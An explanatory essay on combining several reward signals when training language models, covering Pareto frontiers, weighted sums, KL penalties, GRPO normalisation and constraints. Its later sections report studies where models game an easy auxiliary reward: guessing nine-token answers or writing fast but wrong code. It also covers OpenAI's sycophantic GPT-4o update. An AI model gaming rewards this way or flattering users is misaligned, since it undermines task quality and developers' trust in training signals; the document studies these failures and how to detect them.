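Suppose three responses are scored on detail and simplicity. One scores 1 and 0, another scores 0 and 1, and a balanced one scores 0.45 on both. None of them dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto frontier. If detail has weight *w* and simplicity has weight 1 − *w*, their weighted averages are *w*, 1 − *w* and 0.45. Either *w* or 1 − *w* is always at least 0.5, so the balanced response never has the highest average.

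Das and Dennis give a geometric version of this argument for frontiers in general. When the two scores are plotted on a graph, all points with the same weighted average lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. Maximising the average means moving this line outwards until it touches only the last available point. The balanced response lies below the straight line that joins the two extremes, so the moving line always passes it before reaching the last extreme.

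In *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts* (2008), Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues brought this objection to reinforcement learning, using three test problems with known frontiers. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) illustrates it with a mining company that can send its equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a poorer site with both. If the company sells everything at market prices, those prices are the correct weights, and the company may be right to reject the mixed site. But the owner may prefer the mixed site because it partly satisfies two groups of clients, and no set of prices can represent that preference.

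The problem disappears if the balanced response is slightly better. If it scored (0.55, 0.55), it would win with any weight on detail between 45% and 55%. Experiments are needed to show how often language models face an inward-curving frontier. In a test outside language modelling, *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) edited neural networks to reduce bias in their predictions. A method that can reach inward-curving regions produced a frontier similar to the one from weighted sums, but needed fewer settings to cover it.

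### Mixing responses

A language model can give the detailed response half the time and the simple one half the time. Its average scores are then (0.5, 0.5), which are higher than the balanced response's scores on both dimensions.

The balanced response, then, isn't on the frontier when measured by average scores. Qiu and colleagues prove that the average scores attainable by random policies form a convex set, meaning that every point on the straight line between two attainable points is also attainable. Its frontier has no inward curves, so every policy on it maximises a weighted average for some positive weights. Vamplew and colleagues' objection therefore applies to deterministic policies, which always respond to the same situation in the same way, as *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* makes explicit.

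This lets the weighted average reach (0.5, 0.5) on average, but no user receives a response with those scores. Half of them get detail they can't follow, and the other half get a simple answer with no detail. The same problem appears in a medical example from the 2014 survey, where a policy could give one patient full relief with severe side effects and the next patient no relief and no side effects. Its average scores might look excellent, but both patients would have reason to complain.

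The difference depends on when the scores are combined. "Scalarised expected return" means averaging each dimension over all responses and then applying the combining rule. "Expected scalarised return" means applying the rule to each response and then averaging the results. For a weighted average the order makes no difference, but for other rules it does:

| Rule | Even mix, dimensions averaged first | Even mix, rule applied to each response first | Balanced response, either order |
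|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Minimum | 0.50 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Geometric mean | 0.50 | 0 | 0.45 |

The balanced response wins only if the developer applies the minimum or the geometric mean to each response separately. GRPO does this automatically. But a developer who monitors training by taking the minimum of the average scores would see 0.50 for the mix and conclude that it was balanced.

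*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* recommends averaging each score across responses before applying the rule that combines the scores when the same person uses the policy many times and the benefits add up. For example, someone who asks for twenty story ideas may be happy with ten wild ones and ten conventional ones. If each user gets only one response, as with a single medical question, the rule should be applied to each response before averaging.

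The weights also give poor control over the mix. With equal weights, the detailed and simple responses both get a reward of 0.5, so every mix of the two is equally good, including one that never gives a simple answer. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the best policy always gives the detailed response. Qiu and colleagues therefore prefer Tchebycheff scalarisation, which multiplies each dimension's shortfall from its best attainable average by its weight and minimises the largest result. In this example, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 lead to a mix of 60% detailed and 40% simple responses. This controls the mix better, but the rule applies to average scores, so users still get one extreme or the other.

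### The pull of the starting model

The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model can keep some balanced responses alive. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* gives the standard objective as the expected reward minus *β* times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. A larger *β* means a stronger penalty. As *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) shows, the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by *e*<sup>*r*/*β*</sup>, where *r* is its reward, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

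$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\, e^{r(y')/\beta}}$$

Suppose the starting model gives each of the three responses a probability of one third, and the weights are equal. The rewards are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.45. The starting probabilities cancel, and the balanced response gets a probability of

$$\frac{e^{0.45/\beta}}{2e^{0.5/\beta} + e^{0.45/\beta}} = \frac{1}{2e^{0.05/\beta} + 1}$$

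With *β* = 0.1, the exponential is *e*<sup>0.5</sup>, or 1.65, so the probability is 1/4.30, or about 23%. With *β* = 0.01, it is *e*<sup>5</sup>, or 148, and the probability is 1/298, or about 0.3%. A reward difference of 0.05 then leads to nearly all users getting one of the extremes.

Unequal weights make the balanced response even less likely. With *β* = 0.1 and weights of 0.7 and 0.3, its probability falls to about 7%. Using the minimum or the geometric mean instead of a weighted average would raise it to 98%, because both give the extreme responses a reward of 0.

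Starting from a model that favours the balanced response helps only while the penalty is strong. If the starting model gives that response 90% of the time and splits the rest evenly, the response's share drops to 85% with *β* = 0.1 and to 6% with *β* = 0.01. The scale of the scores matters as much as *β*. On a scale of 0 to 10, the difference in reward would be 0.5, so if the starting model gave each response equal probability, *β* = 0.1 would leave the balanced response with 0.3% instead of 23%.

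The penalty also determines the mix of the two extremes when they tie, but if the penalty is weak, the mix is very sensitive to the weights. With *β* = 0.01, equal weights give each extreme about 50%. Changing the weights to 0.51 and 0.49 gives the detailed response 88% and the simple one 12%.

These percentages describe the exact optimum. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) cautions that PPO and GRPO only approximate this objective. GRPO can amplify small reward differences because it divides by the standard deviation. In a group with one response at each extreme and one balanced response, the advantages are +0.71 for both extremes and −1.41 for the balanced response.

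### Can one number be enough?

The limits of weighted sums are part of a wider dispute over whether any single reward is adequate. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that maximising one reward in a rich enough environment could produce all the abilities we associate with intelligence. Its best example is AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go from a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing. Earlier researchers had worked on openings, tactics and other abilities separately. AlphaZero learned to balance influence against territory without a reward for either, because each mattered only as far as it helped the program win.

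*Scalar reward is not enough* argues that the weighted combinations Silver and colleagues have in mind can't favour outcomes in the inward-curving parts of a frontier. This is a good objection to weighted sums, but not to scalar rewards in general, because the minimum of several scores is also a single number and it selects the balanced response.

Its second example is a lexicographic preference, in which no gain elsewhere can make up for even the smallest loss on the most important dimension. No single number can represent this preference if the scores are continuous. But judges often give whole numbers, and a developer could then add the raw secret-keeping score, from −10 to 0, to 0.99 times the average of the other normalised scores. Any leak would lower the reward by at least 1 point, while the other scores could raise it by at most 0.99. Even so, training maximises the expected reward,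 so a 1% risk of a one-point leak would lower it by only 0.01, which a small improvement elsewhere could offset.

The more convincing arguments in *Scalar reward is not enough* are practical. The people who build a self-driving car have to weigh travel time and energy use against the risk of harm, but they usually shouldn't be the ones to decide how much risk is acceptable. The paper proposes learning a set of policies for different preferences, then having an overseer choose one and review what it does. If the choice proves wrong, the overseer can switch to another policy without retraining. Separate scores also help explain a bad decision, because the overseer can see which objective was sacrificed and what another trade-off would have led to.

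Unlike a game of Go, a customer conversation has no clear winner. In *Why Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning?*, Roijers, Whiteson and colleagues take a middle position that fits this difference well. They accept that the value a user ultimately gets from a policy can be expressed as one number, but argue that it is sometimes impossible, infeasible or undesirable to fix the formula for that number before training.

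### Training for several weightings

A developer who doesn't know the right weights can train several models and choose afterwards. The mining company could prepare a plan for each range of mineral prices and pick one when it learns the day's prices. The 2014 survey also describes a system that learned several drug-treatment policies from clinical trials, so that a doctor could choose one for each patient.

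The number of training runs needed grows quickly with the number of dimensions. Trying all combinations of seven weights in steps of 25 percentage points takes 210 runs. Optimistic Linear Support, an established method, reduces this number by using the results of earlier runs to choose new weights. *SURF* (2026) instead adjusts the weights to spread the resulting models evenly along the frontier, which addresses the bunching that Das and Dennis described. Neither method can give the balanced response the highest reward, because both still maximise a weighted sum in each run.

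Other methods adjust the weights during a single run. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025) takes each objective's gradient, the direction of parameter change that would improve that objective, and looks for a combination of the gradients that improves every objective. It stops when no such combination exists. Earlier methods of this kind needed too much computation for models with billions of parameters, and the paper introduces a formula that needs less. But according to *SURF*, a run of a gradient-based method typically ends at one point that the developer didn't specify. That suits a developer who wants to avoid sacrificing any dimension, but not one who wants to compare trade-offs.

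### Learning only from clear improvements

A model can also be trained without adding the scores into a total. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) introduces POLPO, a method that uses only comparisons in which one response dominates another. Suppose three programs get (1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0) on three tests, where 1 is a pass. The first program dominates the third. The second passes only the test that both others fail, so it neither dominates them nor is dominated by them. POLPO therefore raises the probability of the first program relative to the third and doesn't use the second. An average would rank the first program above the second as well as the third.

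They tested it on a small programming task. A program had to return "Fizz" for numbers divisible by 3, "Buzz" for numbers divisible by 11, "FizzBuzz" for numbers divisible by both, and the number itself otherwise. Each of the numbers from 1 to 60 was a separate test. The policy filled in three branches, which the program checked in order.

After 153,600 sampled programs, GRPO trained on the share of tests passed had an average pass rate of 98.07%, but only a 0.03% chance of passing the test for 33, the only number up to 60 divisible by both 3 and 11. With POLPO, the chance of passing that test was 99.28%. Across three versions of the task with five runs each, POLPO reached a 90% chance of a fully correct program in all 15 runs. GRPO trained on the pass rate did so in 7, even with about five times as many sampled programs.

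The fully correct program also has the highest pass rate, so an inward-curving frontier doesn't explain the average's failure here. The likely problem is an intermediate step towards that program. A program that checks for 3 and then for 11 passes 59 of the 60 tests. A correct program has to check for 33 first, and a half-finished version that does so but lacks the branch for 11 passes only 56. Moving to that version lowers the average, whereas under POLPO the two programs are incomparable.

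POLPO would learn nothing from the detailed, simple and balanced responses, because none dominates another. Dominance also becomes rarer as dimensions are added. With seven independent scores and no ties, one of two responses dominates the other only 1.6% of the time. The method therefore works better when one response can pass every test than when the dimensions conflict.

### Setting minimum levels

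Developers often find it easier to name an acceptable level than a weight. They can then maximise one dimension subject to minimum levels on the others. In Safe RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, the policy maximises helpfulness while keeping its average harmfulness below a threshold. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this formulation and calls it the standard one for language models.

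The usual method turns the constraint into a weight that changes during training. For a helpfulness reward *r*, a harmfulness cost *c* and a threshold *d*, the training objective is

$$E[r] - \lambda\,(E[c] - d)$$

where *E* is the average over responses. The algorithm raises the multiplier *λ* while the average cost is above the threshold and lowers it, but never below zero, when the cost is under the threshold. The developer thus chooses the level of harm, and the algorithm searches for the price that achieves it.

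Three recent papers apply the idea. *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives a version of GRPO in which the multipliers act as changing penalty weights. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) reverses the roles, improving safety while limiting how much general ability the model may lose. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and calibrates one multiplier to use during text generation. Its most successful variant, which samples several responses and picks the one with the best combination of helpfulness and harmlessness, performed nearly as well as methods that retrain the model.

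A constraint on an average can exclude the balanced response, just as a weighted average can. Suppose the developer maximises detail and requires an average simplicity of at least 0.4. The best policy gives the detailed response 60% of the time, the simple one 40% of the time, and the balanced one never, for average scores of 0.6 for detail and 0.4 for simplicity. If every response must score at least 0.4 for simplicity, the balanced response is the best choice, because the detailed one is no longer allowed and the simple one has no detail.

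*Every Sample Counts* (2026) imposes a separate constraint for each training example. The model has to stay close to a helpful but unsafe model on ordinary requests, and its probability of refusing has to exceed a threshold on every harmful request. Reliably refusing most harmful requests therefore can't make up for frequently complying with one of them. Because the constraint is on a probability, a threshold of 99% would still allow one failure in a hundred attempts at the same request.

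Minimum levels can also be impossible to meet, in which case *λ* keeps rising until the dimension the developer wanted to maximise hardly counts. Before training, the developer can sample responses from the starting model and count how many meet all the minimums. If none do, the levels may be too strict, or the model may first need example answers that meet them.

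## When the easier objective takes over

When one reward is much easier to earn than another, a model can raise the average of the two by collecting the easy reward and neglecting the hard one. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) works out when this happens and shows it in training runs on mathematics and programming. The paper distinguishes a primary reward, such as one for a correct answer, from an auxiliary reward, such as one for a short answer.

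### Guessing and solving

Suppose a model can respond to a maths problem by guessing, which always gives a short answer, or by trying to solve it. Both rewards are pass-or-fail, and two probabilities describe the situation:

- The compatibility, *η*, is the chance that a response is both correct and short. It is the same for both strategies.
- The primary success rate, *ρ*, is the chance that an attempted solution is correct but long, given that it isn't both correct and short.

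A guess that is wrong still earns the reward for brevity. An attempted solution that isn't both correct and short earns one reward with probability *ρ* and nothing otherwise. The expected reward for guessing is therefore higher by

$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\,(f_1 - f_0)$$

where *f*₁ is the combined reward for one success and *f*₀ the combined reward for none. With a plain average these are 0.5 and 0. If the compatibility is 0.1 and the success rate is 0.3, guessing leads by 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.315:

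| Strategy | Correct | Short | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 10% | 100% | 0.550 |
| Solving | 37% | 10% | 0.235 |

A model that switches from solving to guessing more than doubles its reward, while its accuracy falls from 37% to 10%.

Whether this is a failure depends on what the developer wants. Solving is the better strategy only if the developer values correctness more than 1/*ρ* times as much as brevity (3.3 times in this example). With equal weights, guessing earns the higher reward, and a developer who chose them because they seemed neutral may not have noticed.

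### What the theorem assumes

Theorem 1 in the paper extends this from expected rewards to GRPO's training steps. It covers every rule that treats the two rewards alike, never lowers the combined reward when a response earns an additional reward, and gives a higher combined reward for one success than for none. If *η* and *ρ* are both below 1, the probability of guessing tends to 1 for any initial model probabilities, any update step size and any group size of at least two responses.

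The proof covers a single prompt with three possible actions: guessing, solving, and a third that gets no reward. Each action has its own adjustable parameter, and each update is the average over all the groups that GRPO might sample, so sampling adds no randomness. The proof also assumes no penalty for moving away from the starting model. A language model shares its parameters across millions of possible responses and learns from a limited number of random groups, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a real training run will end the same way.

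It also doesn't show how long the takeover takes. In one of the paper's calculations, the compatibility is 0.1 and the success rate 0.9, and the model initially solves 45% of the time and guesses 5% of the time. Solving becomes more common at first, and guessing reaches 99% only after 10,235 updates. With a compatibility of 0.8, a success rate of 0.5 and different starting rates, it takes a million updates.

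### Nine-token answers

The experiments show that a takeover can happen within an ordinary training run. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for 500 steps on hard maths problems, with a maximum of 512 tokens per response. In one test, the auxiliary reward was for answers shorter than 200 tokens. In the other, it was for a negative final answer, which imitates a faulty grading program, since only about 5% of the correct answers are negative. The table gives pass@4, the share of problems for which at least one of four sampled answers is correct:

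| Training reward | Pass@4 with brevity | Mean length in tokens | Pass@4 with negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.076 | 497 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.634 |
| Plain average | 0.220 | 9 | 0.041 |
| Weights of 9 to 1 for correctness | 0.213 | 9 | 0.616 |
| Minimum of the two | 0.219 | 9 | 0.051 |
| Separate z-scores (MO-GRPO) | 0.217 | 9 | 0.021 |
| Constraint on the auxiliary reward | 0.222 | 9 | 0.040 |
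| Conditional reward | 0.581 | 175 | 0.632 |

With the plain average and the brevity reward, the model learned to write a bare answer template with a guessed number. It earned a higher average reward on the test problems than the model trained on correctness alone (0.60 against 0.35), but fewer of its individual answers were correct (20.7% against 50.3%).

Accuracy had still risen from 4.9% before training, probably because the 512-token limit cut off most of the untrained model's responses. A developer who compared only the start and end of the run would see both scores improve. They would have to compare it with the run trained on correctness alone to see the loss in accuracy.

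Taking the minimum of the scores rewards only answers that are both correct and short, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, but it still failed. This is probably because the model got no reward for learning to solve problems at length before it learned to be brief, while a bare guess was occasionally both short and right. In the test with negative answers, only about one problem in twenty offered any reward.

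The constrained method required at least half of the answers to earn the auxiliary reward, and it adjusted that reward's weight during training. Once the model passed this level, the weight fell to zero within about twenty steps, so the rest of training rewarded only correctness. The model still didn't go back to solving problems. If every response in a group is a nine-token guess, GRPO can reinforce the lucky guesses but has no worked solution to reinforce.

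Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point didn't help much either. With the plain average, accuracy was 20.3% under a weak penalty and 5.4% under a strong one, because the strong penalty let the model learn almost nothing.

Programming tasks gave a similar result. Qwen3-4B earned one reward for passing all the tests and another for a program that ran in under 60 milliseconds. The plain average of the two lowered pass@4 from 0.593 to 0.350, and many of the model's programs were fast but wrong. The conditional reward kept pass@4 at 0.595 and reduced the mean running time from 486 to 434 milliseconds.

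### Why a smaller weight may not help

In the example with guessing and solving, weights of 9 to 1 should be enough to favour solving, because the expected reward is then 0.34 for solving and 0.19 for guessing. But GRPO's division by the standard deviation can cancel the effect of the weights.

Suppose a group contains eight wrong answers, one short and seven long. The short answer gets a reward equal to the weight on brevity, and the others get 0. Its advantage is +2.65 whether that weight is 0.5, 0.1 or 0.001, because the standard deviation shrinks in proportion to the reward. The weight has an effect only in groups where some responses are correct.

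Groups without a correct answer are common on hard problems. Qwen3-4B was right less than 5% of the time before training. If every problem were equally hard for it, about two thirds of groups of eight answers would contain no correct one. The share is higher when difficulty varies.

Li and colleagues calculated how small the auxiliary weight must be for their simplified model to learn to solve the problem when no response can earn both rewards. With a success rate of 0.7, the auxiliary weight must be below 88% of the primary weight. With a rate of 0.5, the limit is 52% or 29%, depending on the model's initial probabilities. With a rate of 0.3 and initial probabilities that favour guessing, even a thousandth of the primary weight is too large. A set of training problems usually includes some very hard ones, so one weight may not be safe for all of them.

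The 9-to-1 weights worked in one case, keeping Qwen3-4B's pass@4 at 0.616 with the reward for negative answers. The same weights failed on Qwen3-1.7B, where pass@4 ended at 0.040. Giving the negative-answer reward a smaller weight delayed the takeover in that model, but every weight tested, from 0.5 down to 0.1, eventually led to almost 100% negative answers.

Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a small weight stays small. In the simplified model, Dr. GRPO is safe whenever the auxiliary weight is less than *ρ* times the primary one. The experiments used Dr. GRPO only with equal weights, and those runs failed, as the theorem predicts. A run with weights of 9 to 1 would have shown whether dividing by the standard deviation is what makes small weights unreliable in practice.

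### Paying for brevity only when the answer is correct

A conditional reward pays for one dimension only if the response satisfies another. The version in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG), uses this formula for a correctness score *P* and an auxiliary score *A*:

$$r = P \times \frac{1 + \lambda A}{1 + \lambda}$$

With *λ* = 1, a wrong answer gets 0, a long correct answer gets 0.5 and a short correct answer gets 1. A wrong guess therefore earns nothing. The main difference from the minimum is that a long correct solution still earns something. The paper proves that in its simplified model, the probability of solving now tends to 1 for any positive *λ*, if attempted solutions sometimes succeed.

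The following breakdown of Qwen3-4B's answers on the test problems comes from the paper's accuracy and brevity rates:

| Answer | Correctness only | Plain average | Conditional reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 12% | 21% | 33% |
| Correct and long | 39% | 0% | 11% |
| Wrong and short | 8% | 79% | 37% |
| Wrong and long | 42% | 0% | 19% |

The conditional reward produced the most answers that were both correct and short, and its answers were 44% shorter on average than those of the model trained on correctness alone. But accuracy dropped from 50.3% to 43.8%, a much smaller drop than with the plain average, and short wrong answers became over four times as common.

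The formula requires one reward to be primary. To choose it, TAG trains the model briefly on each reward alone, measures how far each run moves the model from its starting point, and picks the reward that moves it least. This relies on the assumption that a shortcut usually takes the model into very unusual behaviour. The method chose correctness as the primary reward in every experiment.

The rule could go badly wrong with other scores. A reward that is the same for every response causes no update, so it moves the model least and would become the primary reward. SOTOPIA's secret-keeping score comes close, since it was almost always zero for the behaviour-cloned model. A developer who knows which objective matters most should make it the primary reward instead of relying on the rule.

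*GDPO* tested the same idea earlier with a milder limit of 4,000 tokens. The model earns the length reward only if its answer is correct. Under plain GRPO, adding this to the correctness reward gives totals of 0, 1 and 2. These are double TAG's rewards, so GRPO computes the same advantages for both.

The researchers first tried lowering the weight on length while leaving the reward unconditional. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B with GDPO's separate normalisation and tested it on AIME problems. Before training, the model's accuracy was 55.4%, and 85.6% of its answers were over the length limit.

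| Weight on length | Accuracy, always paid | Over limit | Accuracy, paid only if correct | Over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.1% | 0.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 54.4% | 1.5% | 56.0% | 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 53.8% | 0.8% | 57.7% | 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 54.7% | 3.9% | 57.7% | 32.8% |

Cutting the weight to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed the model's behaviour. Making the reward conditional had a much larger effect. It raised accuracy by 4.6 points at full weight, but it also raised the share of answers over the length limit from 0.2% to 12.3%.

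The paper also concludes that weights become more predictable once the reward is conditional. This is more true of plain GRPO, where the share over the limit rose steadily from 29.2% to 51.2% as the weight fell. With GDPO, nearly all of the change came with the first reduction in weight. The AIME set has only 30 problems, so small differences in accuracy mean little.

### Why normalisation helped in one paper and failed in the other

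Separate normalisation improved results in *GDPO*, but MO-GRPO's version of it did nothing to stop the easier objective from taking over in the later experiments. The length limits explain much of the difference. The limit in *GDPO* was 4,000 tokens, which is enough for several pages of reasoning. Before training, DeepSeek-R1-7B stayed within that limit on 74% of problems from the MATH benchmark and solved 94% of them. The limit in the later experiments was 200 tokens. Only 1.1% of Qwen3-4B's answers were under that limit before training, and its accuracy was below 5%.

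The simplified model also suggests that normalisation should work better when the rewards are easy to combine. With a success rate of 0.9 and groups of eight responses, a model that already solves rather than guesses nearly every time keeps doing so under MO-GRPO if the compatibility exceeds 0.18. With a success rate of 0.8, the compatibility has to exceed 0.49. With rates of 0.75 or below, MO-GRPO did not preserve this behaviour at any compatibility up to 0.6. Even above the threshold, a model that guesses too often at the start can end up guessing every time.

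The papers also use different baselines. *GDPO* compares its method with GRPO on the same two rewards, not with training on correctness alone. Its method scores 53.1% on AIME, above GRPO's 50.2%, but both are below the model's 55.4% before training. Normalisation reduced the accuracy lost to the length reward but did not eliminate the loss.

### Rewards that developers actually use

A reward for negative answers is artificial, and few developers would insist on 200 tokens for a hard maths problem. In *RLMR*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues tested the plain average on two scores that a developer might realistically combine. One came from a model that predicts which piece of creative writing people prefer, and the other recorded whether a text met every requirement in the prompt, such as a word limit. The baseline normalised both scores to the range 0 to 1 and averaged them.

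The paper's own method subtracts a penalty from the score of every text that breaks a requirement, and makes the penalty just large enough to push all such texts below the group's average. In the paper's example, three texts score 8, 8 and 3 for quality, and the second breaks a requirement. Subtracting 4 from the second score gives 8, 4 and 3, with an average of 5, so only the first text gets a positive advantage. If every text in a group breaks a requirement, no penalty can push them all below the average, so the method discards the group.

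These are the results for Qwen2.5-32B. IFEval measures how often a model follows instructions that a program can check.

| Reward | WritingBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.14 | 83.4% |
| Writing quality only | 7.05 | 80.4% |
| Requirements only | 5.73 | 82.8% |
| Plain average | 7.13 | 84.0% |
| Penalty, without filtering out uninformative groups | 7.34 | 87.1% |
| Penalty, with filtering | 7.93 | 86.7% |

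The plain average improved both scores here and beat training on either reward alone. Neither objective took over, presumably because a text can easily be both well written and within its word limit. The penalty did even better, although most of its lead in writing quality came from filtering out groups that offered little to learn from.

The programming experiments in *GDPO* support the same conclusion. They added a reward for code that runs without errors, which is easier than passing every test. On the CodeContests problems, GDPO reduced the share of programs with errors from 13.2% to 2.5%, while the share of tests passed barely changed, from 65.8% to 65.6%. A program has to run before it can pass a test, so the two rewards mostly support each other. On the Taco problems, errors also fell, but the share of tests passed dropped from 48.4% to 45.1%.

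### Where conditional rewards fall short

A conditional reward needs one objective that clearly comes first. In a maths problem that objective is the correct answer, but a conversation may not have one. If SOTOPIA's other scores counted only when an agent achieved its goal, an agent that failed to sell its car would get no reward for staying polite or keeping its secrets. The same mistake would be worse with safety, because if harmlessness were rewarded only when a response was helpful, an unhelpful dangerous response would get the same reward of 0 as an unhelpful harmless one.

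A flaw in the primary score can also still be exploited. Suppose the tests for a sorting program use only three lists. A program that stores the three sorted lists and prints the right one passes every test and runs faster than a real sorting program. A conditional reward would give it full credit for correctness and then add the speed bonus.

As with an all-or-nothing reward, GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every answer is wrong. This is safer than rewarding short wrong answers, but it doesn't teach the model to solve the problem.

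The evidence for TAG comes from synthetic auxiliary rewards and models with up to 30 billion parameters, and its advantage varies. On Llama models with a limit of 128 tokens, TAG reached 65.7% accuracy with 3 billion parameters and 62.7% with 8 billion, compared with 76.6% for both sizes when trained on correctness alone. Several other methods kept accuracy between 55% and 62% because the models learned to reason within the limit, and the constrained method stayed above 60%. With the reward for negative answers, the plain average still ruined both Llama models, while TAG matched training on correctness alone.

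### Weights that change during training

Other researchers keep the sum but adjust its weights as training proceeds. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *DRBO*, tried two rules. The inverse rule gives more weight to dimensions with low scores, and the delta rule gives more weight to dimensions whose scores are rising. They standardised the scores and trained Llama-2-7B to answer questions with citations. The table gives the average of its scores for fluency, correctness and citation quality on two sets of questions:

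| Weights | ASQA | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal and fixed | 46.11 | 32.58 |
| Inverse rule | 47.11 | 31.65 |
| Delta rule | 47.56 | 32.62 |

The gains are small, and the inverse rule did worse than fixed weights on ELI5. On ASQA, it raised the citation score from 48.4 to 51.7 but lowered correctness from 49.3 to 48.7.

*SPARD* (Zhi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combines eight scores from a language-model judge. Every four steps, it multiplies each dimension's weight by *e* to the power of three times that dimension's recent gain, with a deduction if the scores have become more variable. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If two dimensions start with equal weights and only one improves, by 0.1, its weight rises from 50% to 57%. *SPARD* also gives more weight to types of prompt on which the responses differ most in the dimensions that currently matter.

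Its average over seven benchmarks was 50.0 with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 48.5 for a fixed plain average of the rewards and 46.1 before training. With Qwen3-8B, the figures were 63.7, 62.2 and 60.6. The plain average also beat training on a single reward model and training on one overall score from the judge. On five of the benchmarks, changing only the reward weights raised Qwen2.5-7B's average by about 0.6 points over fixed weights, and changing only the prompt weights raised it by about 1.2.

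*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) reports that adjusting the weights during training gave better trade-offs than fixed weights, and in fewer steps. The tests used maths problems and three training algorithms, including GRPO. One of the paper's methods calculates from the gradients how much learning each objective improves the model overall, then gives more weight to the objectives that improve it more.

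None of these results shows that changing the weights prevents a takeover. SPARD and the delta rule favour scores that are rising, and in a takeover the easy score rises first. The inverse rule would move weight towards correctness. Yuan and colleagues did this by shifting weight to lagging scores, and recovered the accuracy that equal weights had lost. But the shift has to come early enough. In the constrained run on Qwen3-4B, the model kept guessing even after the weight on brevity dropped to zero.

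### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI withdrew the update and, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised to change its training methods and the model's standing instructions.

In a longer account, *Expanding on sycophancy*, OpenAI explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and the use of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

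In this real case, adding a useful signal seems to have made a widely used model worse. This can happen with equal weights because adding a third score to an average of two lowers the weight of each existing score from a half to a third, even if nobody meant to make them less important. Users may also give a thumbs-up to an answer because it flatters them, so the new score can reward behaviour that another score was meant to discourage.

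The case doesn't show that a plain average was to blame. OpenAI published neither the weights nor the rule for combining its rewards, and it called its explanation an early assessment. The other changes may also have contributed. This also may not be a case of an easier objective taking over, since the thumbs-up ratings may simply have been a poor measure of answer quality.

### Curves that reveal a takeover

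A developer can often see a takeover coming by plotting each raw score separately during training. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, the share of responses that earned the auxiliary reward rose first, and accuracy then fell. The total reward rose throughout, so plotting it alone would not have revealed the problem.

An early rise in the easy score doesn't always do lasting harm to the harder one. *GDPO* reports runs with a smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in which the length score reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness dipped and then recovered. With plain GRPO, correctness began to fall again after about 400 steps, and the longest responses in each batch grew sharply, although the average length score remained almost perfect. With GDPO, correctness kept improving. In a run with the larger model, making the length reward conditional reduced the early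 dip.

Response length helps distinguish a temporary dip from a takeover. A model that shortens its answers to just under 4,000 tokens is still reasoning, so GRPO can find and reinforce better solutions. But if a model uses only nine tokens when the limit is 200, it is no longer reasoning through the problem. The developer should then pause the run, because removing the brevity reward later may not bring the solutions back.

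Plotting the share of answers that are both short and wrong also helps, since separate averages for brevity and correctness don't always reveal it.

A short training run on correctness alone gives the developer a comparison that the starting model can't provide. If there are several auxiliary rewards, the developer needs a separate curve for each. When the researchers rewarded correctness, brevity and negative answers together, the models learned to be brief first and to give negative answers second. Qwen3-4B's accuracy ended at 1.8%.

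The easier objective can take over late in training. With the reward for negative answers, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters stayed within about 2% of the accuracy of the run on correctness alone for most of its 500 steps. It then collapsed, and its final accuracy was 4.4% instead of 70.8%. A developer who had saved copies of the model during training could have gone back to one from before the collapse.
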